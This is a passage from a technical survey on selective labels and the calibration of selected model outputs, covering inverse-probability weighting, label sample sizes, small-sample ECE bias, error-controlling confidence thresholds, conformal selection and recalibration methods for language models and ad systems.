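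*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers instead of new random decisions. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. The researcher removes those the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares how often the remaining defendants failed to return to court with how often the stricter judge's released defendants did. The comparison is fair only if the two judges had similar defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random.

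### Weighting by the probability of selection

Weighting uses the outcomes that already exist. If case $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of someone acting on it, its outcome stands in for $1/\pi_i$ cases. The estimated signed gap over all $N$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,A_i = 1} \frac{Y_i - S_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose half of the 1,000 loan applicants have a salary and half are self-employed.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Repaid | Weight | Estimated to repay if all approved |
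|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 500 | 300 | 285 | 1/0.6 | 475 |
| Self-employed | 500 | 100 | 75 | 1/0.2 | 375 |

Weighting lowers the estimated repayment rate from 90% to 85%, but the true rate is 80%. The estimate is still too high because the officer also relied on impressions from the interview, which don't appear in the records. Weighting works only if the probabilities reflect everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.

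Every case also needs a reasonable chance of selection. An approved applicant who had a 1% chance of approval represents 100 applicants, so a single default can noticeably change the result. If the officer never lends to people under 21, there are no outcomes for that group to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the experts used no unrecorded information.

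The probabilities can also drift. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of a warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians' response to its alerts depended on their earlier experience with it, so their decisions are hard to predict from past data.

They study a simpler approach for models that predict the risk under standard care, checking calibration only on patients who got no extra treatment. The result holds for all patients if, at a given prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This is the covariance condition from the second section, applied to this case. If the condition fails but the resulting bias stays constant, checking the untreated patients can still show that calibration has changed, but not how good it is.

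### How many labels to collect

For a simple random sample, the number of labels needed to estimate an accuracy of $p$ to within $d$, with 95% confidence, is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

With $p = 0.90$ and $d = 0.03$, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 labelled acted-on cases. If people act on only 5% of a model's answers and the team labels a random sample of all traffic, the team needs about 385 / 0.05 = 7,700 labels to get 385 acted-on cases.

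| Margin of error at 90% accuracy | Labels if sampling only acted-on cases | Labels if sampling all traffic at 5% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 7,700 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 69,160 |

Recording which answers people acted on, and sampling only from those, therefore cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 20. The team can use some of the effort saved to label a separate sample of rejected cases. The table shows how many labels are needed to estimate a single overall accuracy, so a team that wants the same precision for common and rare questions separately needs that many labels for each. Setting a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors also requires labels.

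### Why ECE looks worse in small samples

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 250 answers with confidence very close to 0.90, and a researcher sorts them by confidence into ten bins of 25. By chance, some bins will contain 24 right answers and others 20. The accuracy in a bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 25}$, or 6 percentage points, and differs from 90% by 4.9 points on average. ECE averages the sizes of these differences regardless of direction, so they don't cancel. The researcher will therefore find an ECE of about 5 points on average, although the true value is practically zero.

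With $B$ bins of equal size and $n$ answers at a confidence of about $p$, the ECE that chance alone produces is roughly

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Sampling noise produces some measured calibration error even when a model is perfectly calibrated. With ten bins and accuracy around 0.90, getting the average error from noise below 1 point takes about 5,700 labelled answers. Using fewer bins also reduces this error, but wide bins can hide real miscalibration.

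This bias makes selection look more harmful than it is. If the 250 answers are the acted-on 5% of 5,000 similar answers, chance alone produces an ECE of about 1 point for the full set and 5 points for the acted-on set. A fair comparison uses the same number of answers from each, as in the comparison of selected cases with a random 10% in the replays on public ad and video data.

A researcher can also simulate the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model. The simulation marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, calculates the ECE, and repeats this many times. For the 250 answers, about 95% of the simulated values would be below 7 points, so an observed ECE of 6 would not be good evidence of miscalibration. The signed gap doesn't have this upward bias because positive and negative errors cancel, so it is a better main figure for a small audit.

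### When steps of one run share an outcome

The formulas so far assume independent labels, but an agent may state a confidence at every step of a long task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to give the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. All steps in a run then share the same label, so a 25-step run provides 25 confidence figures but only one success or failure.

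Suppose an agent makes 40 runs of 25 steps each, and 36 succeed, a success rate of 90%. Treating the 1,000 steps as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 points, but the correct margin, based on 40 runs, is about 9 points. A margin of 3 points would take 385 runs, or 9,625 steps.

For measures that use the confidence at each step, such as ECE or AUROC, researchers usually compute an interval with a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole tasks at random with replacement, as many as the original data has, keep every run and step of each task drawn, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing tasks instead of runs matters when the agent attempts each task several times, because those attempts share the task's difficulty.

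Hathidara did this for agents tested live. For the recorded runs, Hathidara resampled individual steps instead, and warns that the resulting intervals understate the uncertainty. A report on an agent should therefore give the number of tasks and runs as well as steps. It should also state whether it averages over steps or runs, since a few long runs can dominate an average over steps. With only a handful of tasks, even the cluster bootstrap is unreliable, and the remedy is to test the agent on more tasks.

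## Setting a threshold that limits errors among accepted outputs

A team with labelled cases can set a confidence threshold that keeps the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones below a chosen limit. This works even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated, as long as they rank right answers above wrong ones reasonably well, because the labels show how often the answers above each threshold are right.

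*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* credits the idea of letting a classifier abstain to Chow (1957) and to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) traces thresholds with the kind of statistical guarantee described here to El-Yaniv and Wiener and to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017).

### The procedure

Suppose a team wants to be 90% sure that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. It picks five candidate confidence thresholds in advance, labels a random sample of 400 answers, and counts the errors above each threshold.

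The error rate in the sample may be lower than the true rate by luck, so the team uses an upper limit instead. If $e$ of the $m$ accepted answers are wrong, the Clopper-Pearson limit is the error rate $U$ at which a sample this good or better would have only a small probability $\delta'$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{e} \binom{m}{k} U^k (1-U)^{m-k} = \delta'.$$

For a single threshold, the limit falls below the true error rate in at most a share $\delta'$ of samples. To keep the chance that any of the five limits is too low to at most 10%, the team uses $\delta' = 0.10/5 = 0.02$ for each threshold (the Bonferroni correction). It then chooses the loosest threshold whose error limit is 10% or less.

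| Accept answers at or above | Accepted | Wrong | Error in the sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.70 | 280 | 24 | 8.6% | 12.7% |
| 0.60 | 400 | 52 | 13.0% | 16.9% |

The team chooses a threshold of 0.90 and accepts 30% of the answers. If it had relied on the error rate in the sample, it would have chosen 0.70, where the true error rate could well be above 10%.

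The guarantee is that, in at least 90% of the samples the team might have drawn, the procedure returns either a threshold with a true error rate of at most 10% or no threshold, in which case the team accepts nothing. This requires that the labelled cases be independent and come from the same source as the future ones, and that the team choose the candidate thresholds without looking at the labels. If the team uses the labelled cases' scores as thresholds, it can keep the guarantee by not counting the case whose score equals the threshold, as Balaji does.

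### The smallest sample that can pass

If none of the accepted answers is wrong, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^m = \delta'$. A threshold can therefore meet an error target $\alpha$ only if the number of accepted labelled cases is at least

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 10% target with 90% assurance and one fixed threshold, this gives a minimum of 2.303 / 0.105, or 22 cases after rounding up. With 20 thresholds, $\delta'$ is 0.005 and the minimum rises to 51 cases.

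| Target error | One threshold | 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 24 |
| 10% | 22 | 51 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 |

These minimums assume that the sample contains no errors. For a 10% target and one threshold, a single error raises the requirement from 22 cases to 38, and two errors raise it to 52. Even if the true error rate above a threshold is 5%, well within the target, 51 accepted cases will all be right only about 7% of the time. Balaji calculates that with 20 thresholds and a sample error of 5%, the team needs about 195 accepted cases. At 20% coverage, getting 51 accepted cases requires about 255 labels.

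Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing the allowance among them. The team starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 90% assurance, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad threshold only if it approves the first bad one in the order, which happens in at most 10% of samples. In the example, the limit at 0.80 is 9.9% without the correction, so 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 pass and 0.70 fails. The team can accept half of the answers instead of 30%.

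The drawback is that the strictest threshold may fail because it accepts too few labelled cases, which ends the search at once. Balaji's version therefore starts at a threshold that should accept enough cases. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) start from several points and divide the allowance among them.

### A looser threshold can have a lower error rate

Lowering a threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers accepted, but it can raise or lower selective error, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Selective error falls if the newly accepted answers are right more often than those already accepted. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme case in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. The most confident 10% of answers are all right, the next 10% all wrong, the next 40% all right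 and the last 40% all wrong.

| Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 50% |

With a target of 20%, it is safe to accept up to 12.5% of the answers or between 50% and 62.5% of them, but not between 12.5% and 50%.

This breaks a simple rule from an earlier method, linear expectation constraints. The rule takes the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is no more than $\alpha$ times the number of accepted labelled cases. The extra error is a safety margin for the next, unlabelled case. The method was meant to limit the selection-conditioned error rate,

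$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of wrong answers accepted}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of answers accepted}]},$$

where the averages run over both the labelled samples a team might draw and the future cases. Wang and colleagues calculated this rate exactly for samples of 25 by going through all 3,276 ways the cases can fall into the four bands. The rule returned a threshold in 46% of samples, and the error rate was 20.8%, above the target of 20%.

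The excess is small and the example is artificial, but it refutes the claimed guarantee. The proof reused an argument that compares the chosen threshold with the one the team would have chosen if it had also known the next case's label. The chosen threshold is at least as strict, so a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens is no higher there than at the other threshold. But selective error can rise, so the argument fails.

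The Clopper-Pearson procedure doesn't have this problem, because its limits hold simultaneously at all candidate thresholds, whatever the shape of the error curve. Testing thresholds in a fixed order is also valid, but it may stop at a bump in the curve and miss a safe, looser threshold beyond it.

### The repair and what it costs

Wang and colleagues correct the rule by starting from a threshold known to be safe, which they call an anchor. They use one labelled sample to establish the anchor's margin $\eta$, which is its coverage times the difference between the target error rate and the anchor's error rate. With a 20% target, an anchor that accepts 60% of answers with 8% error has a margin of 0.60 × (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.072.

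A second sample of $n$ cases then decides how far to loosen the threshold, but the search can include only the next $h$ cases below the anchor in confidence. A new answer falls among those $h$ cases with a probability of at most $h/(n+1)$, and in the worst case it is wrong. The anchor's margin covers this worst case if

$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ bounds the chance that the anchor itself fails the check on the second sample. With 999 cases and a margin of 0.072, $q$ is negligible and $h$ can be about 90, so the threshold can move far enough to accept about 9% more of the answers.

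The repaired rule is cautious. On CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions with a 20% error target, it accepted 77.5% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers, and 7.8% of those were wrong. The anchor alone accepted 67.3%. The original rule accepted almost all the answers, and its 16% error rate was still below the target, so the flaw in its proof did no harm there. Standard tests like those described above also accepted more answers than the repaired rule in 51 of 60 settings.

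The tests and the repair give different guarantees. The repair limits the error rate averaged over the labelled samples a team might draw. Suppose half of the possible samples lead to a threshold with 5% error and the other half to one with 30%, with equal coverage. The average is 17.5%, which meets a 20% target, but a team that sets its threshold once has an even chance of getting the one with 30% error. A team that resets its threshold with a new sample every week would get close to the average over time. The Clopper-Pearson procedure limits how often a sample leads to a threshold whose error exceeds the target, but not how large that error can be.

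Wang and colleagues also state a 95% assurance, but it applies to the anchor's margin. Even if the margin is correct, the guarantee holds only on average over the samples used to loosen the threshold.

### Calibrating on cases that passed the same selection

Conformal prediction is a related family of methods that gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. In the simplest version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a team measures how far a model's predictions were from the truth on labelled cases it wasn't trained on. With 99 such cases and a 90% guarantee, the team uses the 90th smallest error as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If the labelled and new cases all come from the same source, the interval contains the truth at least 90% of the time, however poor the model.

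That 90% is an average over all new cases, and the rate can be lower among the cases someone selects. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which the sets were supposed to miss the true outcome 1% of the time. A laboratory would pursue the compounds whose set contained only the outcome "active", and more than 30% of those sets were wrong.

Jin and Ren's goal is selection-conditional coverage, which requires the sets to contain the truth at the promised rate among selected cases:

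$$\Pr(\text{truth in the set} \mid \text{case selected}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The method computes the margin only from labelled cases that would have passed the same selection. Suppose a laboratory ranks 500 new compounds by predicted strength and selects the top ten. For each selected compound, the method replaces it with each labelled compound in turn and checks whether the replacement would also have reached the top ten. If 40 would have, the margin for a 90% guarantee is the 37th smallest error among those 40. When the selection rule is a fixed threshold on the prediction, the method uses the labelled cases whose predictions are above the threshold.

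This works for almost any rule that a computer can rerun on the labelled cases, as long as the order of the cases doesn't affect the result. A person's choices are harder to handle, because the person would have to judge the labelled cases in the same way. A strict rule also leaves few labelled cases to calibrate on, and with too few the interval can become infinitely wide.

An older criterion, the false coverage rate, is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction set does not contain the true value. The share is taken to be zero when no case is selected, which makes the criterion weak when there is only one new case. If a rule selects that case 1% of the time, the false coverage rate is only 1% even if the set is wrong every time the case is selected.

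### Conformal selection

Conformal selection uses the same ideas to decide which outputs in a batch to accept. Balaji, who credits the method to Jin and Candès, describes how it works for right and wrong answers. Suppose the labelled sample contains $n_0$ wrong answers. Each new answer gets a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of wrong labelled answers that scored at least as high}}{n_0 + 1},$$

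which is small if few known mistakes scored as well as the new answer. The method sorts the $m$ p-values in the batch, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $\alpha r/m$, and accepts those $r$ answers. This step, called the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, keeps the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones at or below $\alpha$. The guarantee is again an average, and a batch with no accepted answers counts as having no errors.

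Balaji shows that the method can fail to accept anything when there are too few known mistakes. With 25 known mistakes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 0.038. In a batch of 100 with a 10% target, the method must therefore accept at least 39 answers or none. If 45 new answers score higher than every known mistake, the method can accept them, because 0.038 is below 0.10 × 45/100. If only 30 do and the rest have much larger p-values, it accepts nothing, even though those 30 may be excellent.

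This problem is worse for better models because they make fewer mistakes to calibrate on. In Balaji's experiments, with the target set at each model's overall error rate, conformal selection accepted nothing in 74% of trials on average. It worked well only for the weakest model, whose labelled samples contained about 108 errors.

### A guarantee can hold while most of its thresholds fail

The guarantee of the Clopper-Pearson procedure counts a sample that yields no threshold as a success. But a team only acts when it gets a threshold, so it needs to know how often those thresholds are wrong. Balaji writes $P_{\text{fire}}$ for the probability that the procedure returns one. A failure can happen only in those samples, so

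$$\Pr(\text{error above target} \mid \text{threshold returned}) \le \frac{\delta}{P_{\text{fire}}}.$$

For 90% assurance, $\delta$ is 0.10. If the procedure returns a threshold in half of all samples, up to 20% of the thresholds it returns could be wrong. If it returns one in 10% of samples or fewer, the guarantee would hold even if every threshold it returned were wrong.

Balaji tested how close actual failures come to this bound by simulating scores for right and wrong answers, so that the true error above every threshold was known. Each setting had 20,000 simulated samples and up to 20 candidate thresholds.

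| Overall error | AUROC | Labelled cases | Target | Samples that gave a threshold | Thresholds that were wrong | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 1.6% | 89% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% | 100% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% | 100% |

The guarantee held comfortably in every setting, with at most 0.3% of all samples leading to a bad threshold. In the last row, with 20 thresholds, a sample needs at least 46 accepted cases without an error, although about 17 of the 78 labelled answers are wrong. A sample can meet this condition only by luck, so meeting it is weak evidence about future answers. In an even stricter setting, only two of the 20,000 samples gave a threshold, and both thresholds were bad. Most failures were mild, typically exceeding the target by 4% to 12% of its value, so an 11% target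 might lead to an error rate of about 12%.

The same problem may have affected a published result. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) split the CommonsenseQA data into a labelled half and a test half 100 times. With a 5% target, they found a threshold for the model Vicuna-13B in only 14 of the splits, where the error on the test half averaged 5.5%. The excess error could also have other causes. Their theorem corrects for trying several thresholds, but the algorithm they ran doesn't, and it keeps searching after a failure instead of stopping. Both halves also come from the same dataset, so a labelled half with unusually few errors leaves more of them in the test half.

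### How much small samples allow

Balaji also tested the procedure on about 37,000 worked solutions from seven open models with up to eight billion parameters each. Five of the models are from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. For each model, between 67 and 158 labelled school mathematics problems were available for setting a threshold. Balaji compared five ways of scoring a solution, including the probabilities the model gave to its words and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states.

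The main results cover 21 pairs of model and score, using three of the scores. When the target was three quarters of a model's overall error rate, 15 of the pairs had a threshold in at most 10% of samples, so the guarantee did not limit the error rate at those thresholds. Testing in a fixed order from a suitable starting point raised average coverage from 5% to 16% and the share of samples with a threshold from 10% to 28%.

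Across the seven models, coverage depended more on the score's AUROC than on the model's accuracy, and the probe had two to three times the coverage of the other scores. In simulations with an overall error rate of 16%, a 12% target and an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 labelled problems were enough to find a threshold in most samples, and about 500 were enough to accept half of the solutions. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough to accept half.

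Recalibration usually can't improve a model's ranking of its answers by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* points out that a model that is right 70% of the time could answer 70% of cases without an error if its ranking were perfect. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order leaves the model just as far from that ideal.

### New tasks and best-of-n

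A threshold's guarantee applies only to cases like the labelled ones. Balaji set thresholds on the mathematics problems, with each model's overall error rate as the target, and applied them to science, common-sense and logic questions. This gave 72 combinations of model, score and new task. In 45 of them, the model's error rate across all answers to the new task was above the target, and in 40 of those 45 the error rate among accepted answers was too. In the other 27, where the new task was easier, the error rate among accepted answers never exceeded the target. In the typical combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers, so the threshold barely reduced it.

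Best-of-N also makes future cases differ from the labelled ones, because a winning answer tends to be less reliable than a single answer with the same score. Balaji set thresholds on single solutions from two models, then applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32 solutions. With word probabilities as the score, the error among accepted solutions rose from 78% to 112% of the target for one model and from 92% to 125% for the other. With the probe, it rose from 87% to 152% of the target for the first model but stayed at about 70% for the second.

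The error still never exceeded the target in more than 5.6% of trials, because most trials produced no threshold. Someone who monitored only that percentage would have missed the problem.

The remedy is to set the threshold on labelled solutions that were selected from among candidates in the same way. This restores the guarantee, but with 32 candidates it cut coverage to 0.5% or less in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where choosing among candidates had made the model much more accurate, coverage rose from 9% to 22%.

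### Coverage and error in question answering

Three of the 2026 papers report how many answers their thresholds let through on factual and common-sense questions. Zong and colleagues applied the Clopper-Pearson procedure to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. They tried 101 thresholds with 95% assurance and three versions of the prompt. Dong and Shinnou used older open models and measured confidence by how much the meaning of ten sampled answers varied. The rows for Wang and colleagues show their repaired rule.

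| Source | Model and questions | Target | Coverage | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 10% | 0% | – |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 20% | 16–25% | 13–17% |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 30% | 43–44% | 24–25% |
| Dong and Shinnou | Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 5% | 66% | 4.4% |
| Dong and Shinnou | Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 10% | 87% | 9.2% |
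| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA | 20% | 78% | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 20% | 39% | 10.4% |

The questions explain much of the difference. GPT-5 mini answered about half of the PopQA questions wrong when nothing encouraged it to abstain, while Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 17% of CommonsenseQA. Zong and colleagues attribute the empty result at the 10% error limit to the size of the labelled sample and the correction for testing 101 thresholds. More labels would help only if the model were right more than 90% of the time on some large enough group of its most confident answers.

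Starting the fixed-order tests from ten points gave mixed results on PopQA. With a 20% target, it raised coverage from 20% to 23% for one version of the prompt. For another version, it produced no threshold, although the ordinary correction had allowed 16% coverage.

Zong and colleagues also let models decide when to abstain. Their prompt asked for a confidence figure, offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and included some principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Using a threshold on its stated confidence instead gave a slightly lower error rate, 32%, at the same coverage. The prompt did better than the threshold for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an older Llama model, but none of these results comes with a guarantee.

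A guarantee also depends on what counts as an error and which cases are in the denominator. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated its wording similar enough to the reference answer, so their limit applies to errors as scored by that program. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) limits errors over all records in a system where a small model handles the easy ones and passes the rest to a stronger model. It counts an answer as an error if it differs from the stronger model's answer. If the small model handles 2,000 of 10,000 records and disagrees with the stronger model on 400 of them, the error rate is 4% over all records but 20% among the answers accepted from the small model. The system would still meet a 5% limit. If the stronger model is wrong on 3% of the records, the true error rate over all records could be as high as 7%.

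## Correcting the confidence of selected outputs

The email assistant from the second section sends replies with a stated confidence of 0.80, but only 60% of them are right. Its developers could lower the stated confidence of replies to questions the stored page doesn't cover, or make the correction depend on how common a question is. They could also change which questions the model answers, or leave the confidence alone and move the threshold for sending a reply. None of these options changes the model, and each has a different drawback.

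### Recalibrating on the selected cases

Recalibration replaces the stated confidence with a corrected value learned from labelled cases. One common method, temperature scaling, works on the raw scores $z_k$ that a model computes for its options before turning them into probabilities. It divides them all by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two options and $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The method has only one number to learn, so a small labelled sample is enough. But with two options, it either lowers every confidence or raises every one, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

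Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence and finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of the confidence levels 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and 65, 78 and 74 of them are right. Accuracy falls from the second level to the third, so the method merges those two, and the corrected values are 0.65, 0.76 and 0.76.

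Developers usually fit these corrections on all of a model's outputs. For the email assistant, that would leave the confidence at 0.80, because 80% of all 1,000 replies are right. Fitting the same correction on only the 400 replies left after the stored page would lower the confidence to 0.60.

Somani and colleagues call this approach Funnel-Aware Recalibration and used it on Microsoft's search ads:

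1. Find the point where the scores drive a decision. In the ad system this is just before the auction, which uses the scores for a quality threshold and for ranking.
2. Label a representative sample of the cases that reach this point under the current filters. They used about 500,000 ads from one week.
3. Fit an ordinary correction to the sample. They used a single isotonic regression for both regions.
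4. Check the result on separate labelled cases from the same point, then check the later stages, where further selection can open a new gap.

The developers don't first need to work out how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the filters, because the sample reflects both.

Somani and colleagues then ran a 20-day A/B test on a random 5% of search requests in two regions. The auction used the original scores for one group of requests and the corrected scores for the other.

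| Effect of the corrected scores | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before the auction | 7.8 to 3.1 points (−60%) | 8.1 to 2.3 points (−71%) |
| ECE on the ads shown | 6.3 to 2.3 points (−63%) | 7.1 to 1.4 points (−80%) |
| Ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Click rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Users who quickly went back after a click | −1.2% | −2.4% |
| Revenue per thousand | +0.2% (not significant) | −0.1% (not significant) |

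The original scores had overstated relevance, so some irrelevant ads passed the quality threshold. Somani and colleagues attribute most of the fall in coverage to the removal of such ads, and the changes in users' behavior fit that explanation. They conclude that the correction had no measurable revenue cost, but don't specify what the "thousand" in their revenue figure counts. The conclusion follows if it counts searches, but if it counts ads shown, the same revenue per ad on fewer ads would mean less total revenue.

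The remaining calibration error is probably somewhat smaller than the values in the table. With 25,000 labelled ads in 50 bins, chance alone can produce an average ECE of up to about 1.8 points.

The correction helps only where selection has worsened calibration. In the public replays described earlier, it cut ECE by 90% and 93% in the two Criteo settings where the click model lacked features, from about 7 points to well under 1. In the other six settings, ECE was at most 1.2 points before correction and fell by less than half a point. A team should therefore measure the calibration gap on its selected cases before paying for the labels that a correction needs.

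### Telling the correction how the selection worked

A correction based only on the score gives the same value to every selected case with that score. Zhuang and colleagues instead base the correction on the information used in the selection, which they call policy-aware calibration. They run the whole system on labelled cases and record each answer it returns, along with the scores that led to its selection.

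The correction depends on how outputs are selected. When a model reasons only if its first confidence is low, Zhuang and colleagues group the cases by first confidence and fit a separate isotonic regression to the second confidence in each group. When a verifier picks the best of several answers, they fit a logistic regression on the winning score, the candidates' average score, the number of candidates and the logarithm of that number, then correct the result with an isotonic regression.

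The average score matters because, as in the earlier example with eight candidates, it helps to show how hard the question is.

| System | Gap after ordinary calibration (points) | Gap after policy-aware calibration (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 to 32 answers | −14.6 to −0.8 | −0.3 to +1.2 |
| Reasoning only when unsure, reasoned answers | as low as −16 | −2.1 to +1.5 |
| Small model passing on 30% of questions, answers to those questions | −8.4 to −2.3 | −0.5 to +0.6 |
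| Selection followed by reasoning | −7.3 to −2.1 with the most candidates | −0.7 to +1.4 |
| Another developer's system, passed-on decisions | −18.1 to +10.7 | −4.4 to +7.4 |

Across 184 settings of the first four types, the signed gaps ranged from −20.5 to +11.7 points before the correction, and all were within 2.7 points of zero after it. As before, the signs are reversed from those in the paper. Zhuang and colleagues fitted the best-of-N correction with 1, 4 and 16 candidates, and it still worked with 32.

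The method carried over less well to new questions. Corrections fitted on one set of data still left answers up to 6.1 points overconfident on unfamiliar datasets. The method also requires the system to store the selection information for every answer, and each group needs enough labels of its own. It can't use information that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression of a patient.

Fan and colleagues correct the winner's curse in ad rankings without any labels from the selected ads. Their method estimates how much of the variation in a model's predictions is random error and moves every prediction towards the average accordingly. They train the same model twice with different random starting points and run both versions on a sample of unlabelled candidate ads. Write $\sigma^2_{\text{retrain}}$ for the average variance between the two versions' predictions for the same ad, and $\sigma^2_{\text{ads}}$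 for the variance of one version's predictions across ads. Both use log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The corrected log-odds are

$$\lambda\,\ell + (1-\lambda)\,\bar\ell, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{retrain}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{ads}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the original value and $\bar\ell$ the average over ads. If retraining accounts for a tenth of the variance, $\lambda$ is 0.9. When the average corresponds to a click rate of 0.20, a prediction of 0.60 becomes about 0.56. The order of the ads stays the same.

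On the altered Criteo data, predicted clicks for the top 2% of ads exceeded actual clicks by 3.2%. The variance correction turned this excess into a shortfall of 0.4%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 1.6% and the two methods together reduced it to 0.9%. The variance correction alone had the smallest error in total clicks, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that total. Using both methods gave a lower ECE on those ads, 1.8 points compared with 2.3 for the variance correction alone.

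The method requires twice as much training, so it isn't an option for someone who uses a commercial language model and can't retrain it. It also misses any error that both versions share, such as the one in the third section, where fitting a straight line led to recommending a useless dose of a treatment.

### Choosing cases whose confidence is reliable

Developers can also keep the model's confidence figures and accept only the cases where those figures are trustworthy. *Calibrated Selective Classification* trains a small neural network, the selector, to do this. Its inputs are the model's confidence in each possible answer and several measures of how unusual the case is compared with the training data. For labelled cases $i$ and $j$, the main part of the training penalty is proportional to

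$$\sum_{i,j} g_i\, g_j\, (Y_i - S_i)^2\, (Y_j - S_j)^2\, k(S_i, S_j),$$

up to a final square root. Here $g_i$ is how strongly the selector favours accepting case $i$, and $k$ is large when two confidences are close. The penalty is therefore high if the selector accepts two cases with similar confidence whose outcomes were both far from it. A second term keeps the selector from rejecting everything.

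This penalty is an upper bound on the calibration error, and it isn't zero even for a calibrated model. An answer with a confidence of 0.50 always differs from the outcome by 0.50, even if such answers are correct half the time. Training therefore favours both well-calibrated cases and, to some extent, confident ones.

The selector has to work on data unlike its training data, so the developers train it on altered cases, such as distorted photographs. The user chooses the coverage, and the developers use unlabelled cases to set the selector's threshold for that coverage. With 1,000 unlabelled cases from the same source as future cases, the chance that true coverage is more than 5 percentage points below the chosen level is less than 1%.

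On altered photographs and lung scans, the trained selector's selective calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, was 18–25% lower than that of simpler rules such as accepting the most confident predictions. On the lung scans, the confidence rule mostly accepted patients with a predicted cancer risk near zero and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed cancer. The trained selector accepted a more typical mix of patients. Selection reduces coverage, since rejected patients get no usable risk figure. The main results include Brier scores but not accuracy.

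A selector alone can't help if the confidence is wrong everywhere. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore train a selector and a correction together. They give a theoretical example in which one temperature would correct most cases, but in a minority of unusual cases the model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is higher. A single temperature can't correct both groups, and a selector alone can't find a calibrated group because the ordinary cases are miscalibrated too. Rejecting the unusual cases and correcting the rest solves the problem.

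Doing the two steps in sequence can fail in this example, whichever comes first. Fitting the temperature first means fitting it to all cases, which gives a compromise value that is wrong for the ordinary ones. If the selector comes first, it uses the uncorrected confidence and may reject ordinary cases, because their errors are larger before the correction.

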